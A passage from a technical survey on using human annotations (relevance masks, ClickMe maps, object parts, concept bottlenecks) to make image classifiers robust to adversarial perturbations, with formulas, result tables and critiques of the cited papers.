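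Here p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k, and A_d is 1 if the person marked pixel value d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term adds up the squared gradients at the marked pixels, so training pushes these gradients towards zero.

Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients at the relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large these should be, and even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from any border between classes. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels, because people mark imprecisely. Validation accuracy can't be used to choose λ₁, since held-out images from the same collection contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues raise λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about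 equally large.

One of their tests was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network trained normally reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same architecture on plain MNIST. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy matched the plain MNIST level.

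People may not need to mark every image. On a toy dataset that two different rules could solve, marking about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also tried a method without marks, in which they trained a network, found the pixels where its gradients were largest, penalised gradients there and trained again. Repeating this produces a series of networks that rely on different features. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although later repetitions sometimes produced networks that relied on the squares again. A person still has to inspect the networks and pick one.

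Ross and colleagues mention adversarial examples only as a possible future use. A rough calculation shows how much a mask alone could help a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights of equal size. If people mark 60% of the pixels as irrelevant, the penalty removes those weights completely, and the correct class keeps the same lead, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget 2.5 times as large as before. For an ℓ2 attacker the factor is only about 1.6. A classifier that failed at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 would now fail at 2.5/255, still far below the usual 8/255. The classifier can also still rely on the fragile texture of the animal's fur, which lies in the unmarked 40%.

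### Attacking only the irrelevant region

A zero gradient at a training image guarantees little about the images around it. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues demonstrated this with points in a plane whose vertical coordinate was irrelevant to their class, so the border between the classes should have been vertical. With the gradient penalty, it was vertical at every training point but curved everywhere else, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. The border became straight only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

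They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that infers a function from data. Even if the gradient in the irrelevant direction is known with certainty to be zero at every training point, the output still changes along that direction, and the minimum change shrinks only as the assumed functions get smoother. But a very smooth function may be unable to follow the relevant feature. The proof does not cover neural networks, though the experiment with points in a plane did use one.

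Their alternative is to confine adversarial training to the marked region. With m equal to 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and w as a weight, the objective is:

minimise over θ the sum, over training images, of [ L(θ, x, y) + w · max L(θ, x + δ ⊙ m, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ ]

The symbol ⊙ denotes value-by-value multiplication of the two arrays, so the attack can change only the marked pixels. The limit κ can be large, because no change to an irrelevant region should affect the label. Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum with PGD or interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer to get a guaranteed range for the output. They recommend the interval method only for networks of fewer than four layers.

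This kind of training works poorly when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weighted sum trained on inputs with random noise added to the irrelevant features. Before this noise is added, each of the D irrelevant features in the training data is a perfect copy of the label, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. The relevant feature ends up with a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, its weight is 0.5 if there are 10 irrelevant features but only 0.1 if there are 90, in which case the irrelevant features share the other 0.9.

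Heo and colleagues therefore also combined the two approaches. They made a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the picture and switches sides at random. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background reveals the class, and photographs of skin lesions, where half of the non-cancerous cases show a coloured patch. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images, such as non-cancerous lesions without a patch.

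| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD on the marked region | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD on the marked region and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Combining the gradient penalty with interval training works much better on Decoy MNIST because the two methods have different weaknesses. The gradient penalty made the network almost insensitive to both the decoy and the digit, and its sensitivity to the decoy was still 26% of its sensitivity to the digit. Interval training reduced this ratio to 5% but left a large gradient at the decoy. On the leaves, PGD alone did slightly better than PGD combined with the penalty.

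These figures measure accuracy on images whose misleading cue no longer works, not robust accuracy, because nobody attacked the digit, the leaf or the lesion itself. The training uses adversarial examples, but it perturbs only regions that the label should not depend on, so it does not directly address fragile patterns on the object.

Heo and colleagues call the marking laborious. Software can do some of it when the irrelevant feature, such as a coloured patch, looks the same in every picture. Salient ImageNet, one of their test sets, goes beyond such simple cases by using maps of where individual neurons respond, which people then judge as relevant or irrelevant. It covers 52,521 images in 232 classes.

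### The neural harmonizer

People can mark the parts of an image they find important instead of the parts to ignore. ClickMe, an online game, collected such marks for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. A player selects the regions of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object. These regions appear on a blank canvas, where a partner, the image network VGG-16, tries to name the object as fast as possible. The importance of a pixel is the share of players who selected it. Because the partner is a network, players may have learned to some extent which regions help a network.

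*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares these maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. The score is the rank correlation between the two maps, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human players (0.66), so 100% means that a network's maps match people's as well as people's match each other's. The best network scored 38%. Only half the networks beat a single average of all the ClickMe maps, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture. Beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks scored lower. One of the most accurate, with 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%.

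To raise the agreement, Fel and colleagues built a training method that they call the neural harmonizer. If φ is the human map for an image and g(x) is the network's gradient map, the loss is:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g(x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖₂ + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

The middle term compares the maps in four steps.

1. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, so that the network gets credit for looking in roughly the right place.
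2. z rescales each map to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance.
4. The loss adds up the distances between the two maps at all sizes.

For pictures without a human map, training uses only the classification loss. Agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. This corresponds to a rise in the raw correlation from about 0.19 to 0.48. The network's ImageNet accuracy also rose by 4%. Agreement with people also rose for three other networks, with equal or better accuracy.

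The rescaling in step 2 makes training easier but limits what the method can do against attacks. The middle term would not change if all of a network's gradients doubled, so it controls where the network is sensitive but not how sensitive it is. The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how large the gradients are compared with the lead of the correct class, so any gain in robustness must be indirect.

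### Where successful perturbations fall

Some of the same researchers later attacked harmonized networks. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran PGD with an ℓ2 limit on 283 networks, 14 of them harmonized, and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They recorded the perturbation's size and used rank correlation to measure how closely its location matched the picture's ClickMe map.

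More accurate networks needed larger perturbations to fool them (rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size). But those perturbations were less likely to fall on the parts of the image that people find important (correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and agreement with ClickMe). For the most accurate network, at 89.57%, the perturbations had a correlation of −0.15 with the human maps, so they fell mainly on the background. For a network with 78.98% accuracy, the correlation was 0.38.

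Harmonized networks did well on both measures. Successful perturbations matched the human maps more closely than they did for any other network, and in one example they distorted only a monkey's face. Fooling a harmonized ResNet-50, which was trained with human maps but without adversarial training, took perturbations with an average size of 14.69. That is about 60% of the 23.95 needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was 14% less accurate.

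This comparison depends on a weak attack. Linsley and colleagues gave PGD only three steps at each budget, and an attack that stops early overestimates the smallest perturbation that works, possibly by more for some networks than for others. As a check, they ran a slower, stronger attack on 100 networks and 100 pictures. It ranked the networks similarly, with correlations of 0.71 for size and 0.87 for location. This supports the general trends more than the exact figures for the harmonized networks. They also don't report accuracy at a fixed budget or AutoAttack results, so nobody can place harmonized networks on the leaderboard scale.

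Linsley and colleagues care where a perturbation falls because they expect one on the important parts of an image to affect people too, which would make it more noticeable and less useful to an attacker. They did not test this by showing people the attacked images. A perturbation that covers a monkey's face can still be too faint to notice, in which case it is as dangerous as one in the background.

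### Whether human-looking gradients are enough

Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that look meaningful to people, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. Changing a picture of a dog to raise such a network's score for "cat" makes cat-like shapes appear, whereas with an ordinary network the change looks like noise. These gradients are usually a by-product of robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) tested whether training a network directly to have them would make it robust.

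Their loss adds a term for each class k that compares the direction of the network's gradient with a target direction g:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ · Σ_k [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_k(x), g(x, k) ) ]

Here f_k is the network's score for class k. No human marks are involved. A simple choice for g is the difference between the average picture of class k and the picture x. A more refined one comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can thereby estimate how to make a picture more probable. By Bayes' rule,

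∇ log p(k | x) = ∇ log p(x | k) − ∇ log p(x)

so Ganz and colleagues take the change that makes the picture more probable as a member of class k and subtract the change that makes it more probable as a picture of anything. They trained only on unaltered images and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
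|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients towards class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
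| Vision transformer | Gradients towards class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Vision transformer | Gradients from a diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

This is the clearest evidence among these methods that robustness can rise without adversarial training, but the comparison with adversarial training is less clear. The ResNet-18 with diffusion gradients lost 15 points of clean accuracy and stayed well behind ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255. The vision transformer did much better than its adversarially trained counterpart on most measures, but that baseline was unusually poor because vision transformers are hard to train adversarially from scratch on a small dataset. The same caveat applies to STL, which has only 5,000 training images. On STL, diffusion gradients gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255 and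 adversarial training gave 28.30%.

The method can work even though the cosine, like the harmonizer, ignores the length of the gradient. For example, when a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights of a given ℓ2 length that put the average pictures of two classes furthest apart in score are those that point from one average to the other. An ℓ2 attacker then has to move a typical picture further to change its class. Aligning the gradients with differences between classes therefore favours features that are large relative to the attacker's budget, which is one of the requirements for a feature in this defence. This also fits the results, which are better under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

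Some of the robustness could come from the diffusion model's training, and not only from its gradients looking meaningful to humans. Ganz and colleagues compute these gradients on images with a moderate amount of noise, so the target gradients are those of a classifier of noisy images, which has to rely on features that survive noise.

Alignment also helped when added to adversarial training. For a larger network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% at 8/255 and ℓ2 robust accuracy from 57.41% to 62.66%. These gains are smaller than those over ordinary training, as one would expect if both methods remove many of the same fragile features.

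Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the link between robustness and human-looking gradients geometrically. Realistic pictures fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A change along the manifold turns one realistic picture into another, while a change off the manifold adds something like static. A gradient looks meaningful if most of it lies along the manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues measure the part that does not:

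off-manifold share = ‖∇f − ∇f_on‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f_on is the component along the manifold. They prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the average squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise, divided by the average squared change from all of the noise. So a network has human-looking gradients exactly when it is *relatively* insensitive to static.

But a network can be relatively insensitive to static and still be easy to attack. Suppose its gradient has a length of 5, with a component of 3 along the manifold and 4 off it. The off-manifold share of the squared length is 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces the off-manifold component to 1, that share falls to 10%, and the gradient looks much more like part of a picture. But the effect of an ℓ2 attack per unit of budget falls only from 5 to about 3.2.

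Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure towards robustness. Weakly robust networks were accurate but sensitive to static. Moderately robust networks were insensitive to static, stayed accurate and had the most human-looking gradients. With still more pressure, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the manifold, their accuracy fell and their gradients became less human-looking. The same pattern appeared with adversarial training, gradient penalties and training on random noise.

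Such gradients also do not show that a network uses causal features. Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal. By this definition, a background that correlates with the class is part of the signal. In the collection of cows and gulls, the best classifier's gradient would highlight the grass as well as the cow, and people would easily recognise both.

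### Replacing the human with an explanation program

Since human marks are expensive, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called LIME to find the features that a network should ignore. LIME hides parts of a picture in many combinations, records the network's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. A part with a large weight had a large influence on the output.

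Wang and colleagues flag a feature as spurious if its influence or gradient is large in the classifier but not in a well-trained ResNet-50 used as a reference, or if its influence varies a lot when the picture changes slightly. They then hide the flagged features in the training pictures, penalise the gradients on them as Ross and colleagues do, and add adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. After retraining, they run LIME again and repeat the cycle. They report substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

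"Spurious" here means little more than that one network's output differs from another's or is unstable. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of zero on the ImageNet leaderboard, so agreement with such a reference network is weak evidence that a feature is safe. The training also includes adversarial examples, which would raise robustness even without LIME. Only a comparison with the same adversarial training without the hiding and the penalty can show what the explanations add.

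Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It gives a lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, which is the correct class's lead divided by the size of the gradient, but it leaves the flagged features out of that gradient. They assume only that the gradients at flagged features are small, and an attacker can combine the effects of many small gradients. If a thousand flagged pixel values each had a gradient of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift the score by about 0.31, which the formula counts as zero.

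### Object parts

A relevance map shows that the front of a car matters, but it doesn't identify the headlights. Part annotations do, because people outline and name each part. A classifier can then find the parts first and use them to work out the label, which is closer to deciding from named features than any method based on relevance maps.

ROCK (2022), short for "Recognizing Object by Components with human prior Knowledge", uses a segmentation network to assign pixels to parts such as a head or a leg. A second stage scores the resulting map against what people have specified in advance about each class's parts, and picks the class with the best score. In the original experiments, ROCK was more robust than ordinary classifiers under several kinds of attack. PartImageNet++ (2026), which presents a collection of part annotations, objects that one of ROCK's steps is not differentiable. PGD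 cannot follow gradients through such a step, so it may miss adversarial examples and make ROCK's robust accuracy look higher than it is.

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by making both stages differentiable. Its model also starts with a segmentation network, but replaces the written rules with a very small neural network. One version of this small network receives a shrunken copy of the part map, and another receives only a summary of where each part is and how far it extends. Neither receives the original pixels, so the texture of a cow's coat can influence the label only by changing the part map.

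They trained the two stages together on adversarial examples and compared the result with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on three datasets. The part-based models had higher clean and robust accuracy on all three, without more training images or a larger network. At the same level of robustness, their clean accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. Since both models used adversarial training, this gain comes from the parts and their annotations. The comparison doesn't show whether parts would protect a classifier trained without adversarial examples.

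Part-based models require somebody to outline the parts in every training image, which long restricted them to small datasets. PartImageNet++ extends the annotations to all thousand ImageNet classes, with 100 annotated images per class, or about 8% of the training set. A segmentation network trained on these images then produced approximate part labels for the rest. The classifier has a conventional architecture with extra layers that learn to predict the parts during training, and PartImageNet++ reports that it is more robust on ImageNet than strong baselines.

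This design is easier to scale up, but it ties the decision less closely to the parts. In the models of Sitawarin and colleagues, all the information about the picture passes through the part map. A conventional classifier that learns about parts only as an extra task can still use any other pattern in the pixels, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on the parts. In both designs, an attacker can still target the part detectors.

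## Deciding through named concepts

In the part-based models of Sitawarin and colleagues, all information about a picture had to pass through a map of named parts. A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to any property that people can name and mark, such as a black wing on a bird or a bone spur in an x-ray. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They wanted people to be able to inspect and correct a model's reasoning, and did not test the design against adversarial attacks.

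### Two stages

The model computes f(g(x)). The concept detectors, g, turn the image x into k numbers, one per concept, and the final rule, f, computes the label from those numbers alone. A developer can convert almost any network to this form by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that ties each unit to one concept. Only the training images need concept annotations.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to predict the label from those same annotations. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both stages at once:

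minimise over f and g the sum, over training images, of [ L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(x), cⱼ ) ]

Here cⱼ is the annotated value of concept j, L_Y is the loss for the label, and L_C is the loss for one concept. The model is an ordinary network when λ is close to zero and behaves like sequential training when λ is very large.

Koh and colleagues trained such models on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models slightly outperformed an ordinary network. On the birds, the error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

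The design also lets a person correct a concept. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one number, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the annotated values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, whose units no longer matched their concepts well. To use correction as a protection against attacks, somebody would have to check the concepts of every picture.

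A small example shows what the design protects and what it doesn't. Suppose a model detects hooves (a), a muzzle (b) and feathers (c), each with a score from 0 to 1, and uses these rules:

cow = 2a + 1.5b − 2c

gull = −a − 0.5b + 2c

A photograph of a cow gets the concept values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The cow score is 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the gull score is −1.1. An attacker then makes pixel changes too small for a person to notice, which lower the hooves value to 0.2 and raise the feathers value to 0.7. The cow score falls to 0.4 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.2 and the gull score rises to 0.8, so the model classifies the photograph as a gull. The attack made the concept detectors fail, but the final rule remained sound, since an animal with feathers and no hooves is probably a gull.

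### Whether a named concept is also a causal one

People choose concepts for a bottleneck because they can name them and because the concepts help to predict the label. Neither reason makes a concept a cause of the label, and Koh and colleagues say their method doesn't require it to be one. In their example, swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, and a model can still use it to predict the arthritis grade. They also point out that overwriting a concept changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Overwriting can therefore show only that a concept has a causal effect on the model's output.

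Even when a concept is a stable effect of the class, its detector may rely on something else. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every picture of a crow is labelled as showing black wings, even if the wings are out of view. The concept labels then depend only on the species, so anything that helps to identify the species, including the background, also helps to predict the colour of the wings. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding consistent with this by Margeloiu and others (2021), who mapped the pixels that influenced a single concept and found that the map didn't show where in the picture that concept was.

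A bottleneck can still reduce reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, while the joint and independent bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong. They attribute the difference to many species sharing each attribute. Black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds, so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. They acknowledge that this depends on the chosen concepts. A concept that belongs to only one species would be as closely tied to the background as the species is. The 48.2% error is also still large, more than twice the joint model's error on the original photographs.

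### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can also carry information about other features of the image, which researchers call information leakage. Suppose that, in the cow-and-gull collection, a model gives hooves a score of 0.98 when the cow stands on grass and 0.90 when it stands on sand. A person reads both scores as "has hooves". But if the final rule multiplies this score by 20, the grass adds 1.6 points to the cow score, so the label depends on the grass even though grass is not one of the concepts.

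Joint training can reward leakage, because extra information in the scores lowers the first term of the loss if it helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the bird task, so a loss on one concept counts a hundredth as much as an equal loss on the label.

Leakage undermines this defence's central claim, because a developer can no longer infer from the architecture alone that the label depends only on hooves, muzzles and feathers. An attacker may be able to change the label by shifting many scores slightly without turning any concept from "present" to "absent", so anyone monitoring the list of concepts would not notice the attack.

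The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final rule. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but making predictions less accurate. Another option is to train the detectors without influence from the label. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate, because f learns from perfect annotations and then has to work with imperfect predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise that mitigates leakage. Sequential training can't rule leakage out, because f still receives exact scores and can learn from whatever else they contain.

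Rounding can strengthen or weaken an attack, but it doesn't make the detectors harder to fool. In the example above, the rounded values change from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), so the cow score falls from 3.5 to −0.5, a larger drop than without rounding. If the attacker had only managed to lower the hooves score to 0.6, rounding would have cancelled the change. Rounding also blocks the gradients that PGD follows, as the non-differentiable step in ROCK did, so a tester has to attack the unrounded scores.

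### Attacks on the pixels

Sinha and colleagues tested how easily small changes to the pixels can alter the concepts. Their attacker has an unusual goal, which is to change the concepts as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. In a hospital, such an attack could make a model report a serious bone spur that isn't there, without changing the overall grade. They tried three versions:

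- An erasure attack pushes the score of a concept that the model had detected below the threshold for "present".
- An introduction attack pushes the score of an absent concept above that threshold.
- A confounding attack does both at once.

They ran the attacks on 500 test images from each of three datasets: the birds, the knee x-rays and a version of the MNIST digits with twelve concepts. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. For the x-rays, whose concepts are graded, a concept counts as erased if its value changed by more than 2.

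| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4%, so a test that targets only the label can miss this weakness. Joint training produced the most fragile concepts. Sinha and colleagues think this is because it makes concepts more likely to pick up spurious links to the label.

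The last two rows use their remedy, adversarial training with perturbations that target the concept predictions instead of the label. The hybrid version trains only the detectors for the first half of training, then the whole model at a lower learning rate.

The confounding attack gives the most worrying result. Sinha and colleagues divided the number of concepts detected both before and after the attack by the number detected at either point. For the jointly trained bird model this ratio was 0.20, so most of the concepts a person would read as the reason for the label had changed, even though the predicted species hadn't. Some of this could be redundancy, since a species has many attributes and the rule may need only a few of them. It is also consistent with the exact scores carrying information that the list of concepts doesn't show. Adversarial training with the hybrid method raised the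 ratio to 0.54.

These attacks keep the class fixed, so they measure the stability of the concepts, not robust accuracy, and their results can't be compared with leaderboard figures. The results show that naming a concept didn't make its detector robust, and that adversarial training provided much of the missing robustness.

Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck itself improves robustness. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Rasheed and others (2024), who reported that concept bottleneck models kept more accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks, especially with sequential training. But this advantage may disappear under strong attacks, and a defence has to be judged by the strongest attack within the budget.

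### Attacks on a generator's hidden code

Zhang and colleagues suspected that researchers disagreed about bottlenecks because they were measuring different things. To compare several kinds of change, they started from an image generator rather than photographs. The generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers, called its latent code, into a picture, and theirs also has an internal layer of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. They could alter the latent code, which changes the picture in ways that have no names, or switch a concept, which changes a named property before the generator draws the picture. Neither method limits how much pixel values can change, and both may produce differences that a person can see.

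The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same network after it was trained. It shows how many generated bird pictures each model still classified correctly under a strong gradient attack, which searches for the most damaging change to each picture.

| What the attacker changes | Attack budget | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
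| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck improved robustness to attacks on the latent code but reduced it for attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but also gives the attacker a new target.

The bottleneck model's advantage disappeared under random noise. Noise added to the latent code changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary network's at every noise level, for example in 76.6% of cases against 74.6%, though none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The bottleneck model may therefore have withstood the deliberate search better only because its gradients guide the search less well. An attack that doesn't use gradients could settle this.

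The bottleneck did no better under randomised smoothing either. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough majority, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can overturn it:

guaranteed radius = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues added the noise to the latent code, so the guarantee covers changes to that code and not to pixels. At σ = 0.1 on the bird pictures, the smoothed ordinary network kept the right answer for 81.7% of them, with an average radius of 0.103. The bottleneck model kept it for 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092.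 When the noise switched concepts at random instead, each model had a guarantee against even one switched concept for at most about 1% of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when the classes resemble each other. On an easier dataset to which they had added ten similar classes, latent noise changed the ordinary ResNet-50's answer in 8.0% of cases and the bottleneck model's in 6.1%. But the suggestion is hard to rely on, because when the underlying network was DenseNet-161, the noise changed the ordinary model's answer in 6.7% of cases and the bottleneck model's in 10.0%.

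They also tested PixPNet, a prototype network, which learns a set of typical image patches during training and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them. People can then see which parts mattered, although nobody has to name the prototypes. PixPNet was less stable than the ordinary ResNet in all four comparisons. With moderate latent noise, for example, it changed its answer in 28.7% of cases, against 24.0% for the ResNet. Matching a picture against recognisable parts protects a classifier no better than naming concepts does if small changes can disturb the matching.

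A changed answer in these tests is not always an error. Switching five of a bird's fifteen attributes may make it look like another species, and a person might change the label too. Zhang and colleagues also used only generated pictures and only models whose bottleneck was added after training, and they say their results do not replace tests with pixel attacks.

### Attacks on the concept values

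A simpler kind of analysis skips the image and asks how far the concept values would have to move to change the label. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, works this out for a final rule that is a weighted sum. To make class t overtake the correct class y, the shortest change has the length

(lead of y over t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂

where w_t and w_y are the weights of the two classes. In the earlier example, the cow leads the gull by 3.9 points and the weights differ by (3, 2, −4), which has a length of 5.39. The shortest change is therefore about 0.72, and it moves the concept values from (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) to about (0.50, 0.53, 0.64).

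Sridhar proposes a defence called SPECTRA, which adds a term to the training loss to increase this distance for the final rule. The test used 15 bird species with 312 attributes. The abstract reports that the distance, measured as the smallest successful change, rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline, but these two results come from different models. The model with a distance of about 4,250 had an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The model that lost only two percentage points of accuracy had a distance of 14.3.

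The larger distance is also impossible. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, about 17.7, apart. If the model gives at least two labels, every picture's list must therefore have another list within that distance that gets a different label. Even a distance of 14.3 would mean completely reversing about 204 of the 312 attributes, and two bird species hardly differ that much. The formula may be producing these numbers because it divides by the difference between the classes' weights, which becomes very small if training makes those weights nearly equal.

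A larger distance between concept lists would in any case protect against pixel attacks only if the concept detectors were stable. Sridhar argues that a concept change of length d needs a pixel change of at least d/L, where L is the most that the concept values can change per unit of pixel change. This is correct, but L can be so large for an ordinary deep network that the guarantee is useless. With L = 100, the concept change of 0.72 could require a pixel change of only 0.0072 in the ℓ2 norm, far below the usual limit of 0.5. The new loss term does not reduce L, because it depends only on the annotated concepts and the weights of the final rule. Sridhar shows two bird photographs on which a pixel attack or noise fooled the undefended model but not SPECTRA, but two images are too few to measure robust accuracy.

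### Outvoting a few wrong attributes

The final rule can help in another way, by tolerating some mistakes. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, build on a model that first estimates the probability of each value of several attributes, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, a model that can compute exact probabilities for combinations of variables, then supplies the probability of each class given each combination of attributes. The original model adds these up over all combinations:

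P(class | image) = Σ over combinations a of [ P(a | image) · P(class | a) ]

Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and the only other sign is blue and square with an arrow. Each detector gives the correct value a probability of 95%. An attack on the colour detector lowers the probability of "red" to 5% and raises that of "blue" to 95%. The combination "blue, round, slash", which no sign has, now gets a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. The circuit has learned nothing useful about this combination and may assign it to either class.

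Chen and Zhao's robust version groups combinations by the class they are closest to. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. If d is the smallest distance between combinations that belong to different classes, each class also claims the unused combinations within the radius

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

of its own, where the brackets mean rounding down. The two signs differ in all three attributes, so d = 3 and r = 1, and a combination with one wrong attribute still counts for the right class. After the attack on the colour, the no-entry sign's group has a probability of 90.7% and the other sign's group has 9.3%. But if the attacker also reverses the shape detector, these figures swap and the model gives the wrong answer. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle.

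The accompanying guarantee limits how much an attack can change the class probabilities on average, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. It assumes that the attributes are independent of each other once the image is known. It also assumes that the detectors are randomised and satisfy a condition called differential privacy, under which no change within the attacker's budget can multiply the probability of any output by more than e^η. With K attributes, the limit for the robust version is then

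e^(Kη) − 1

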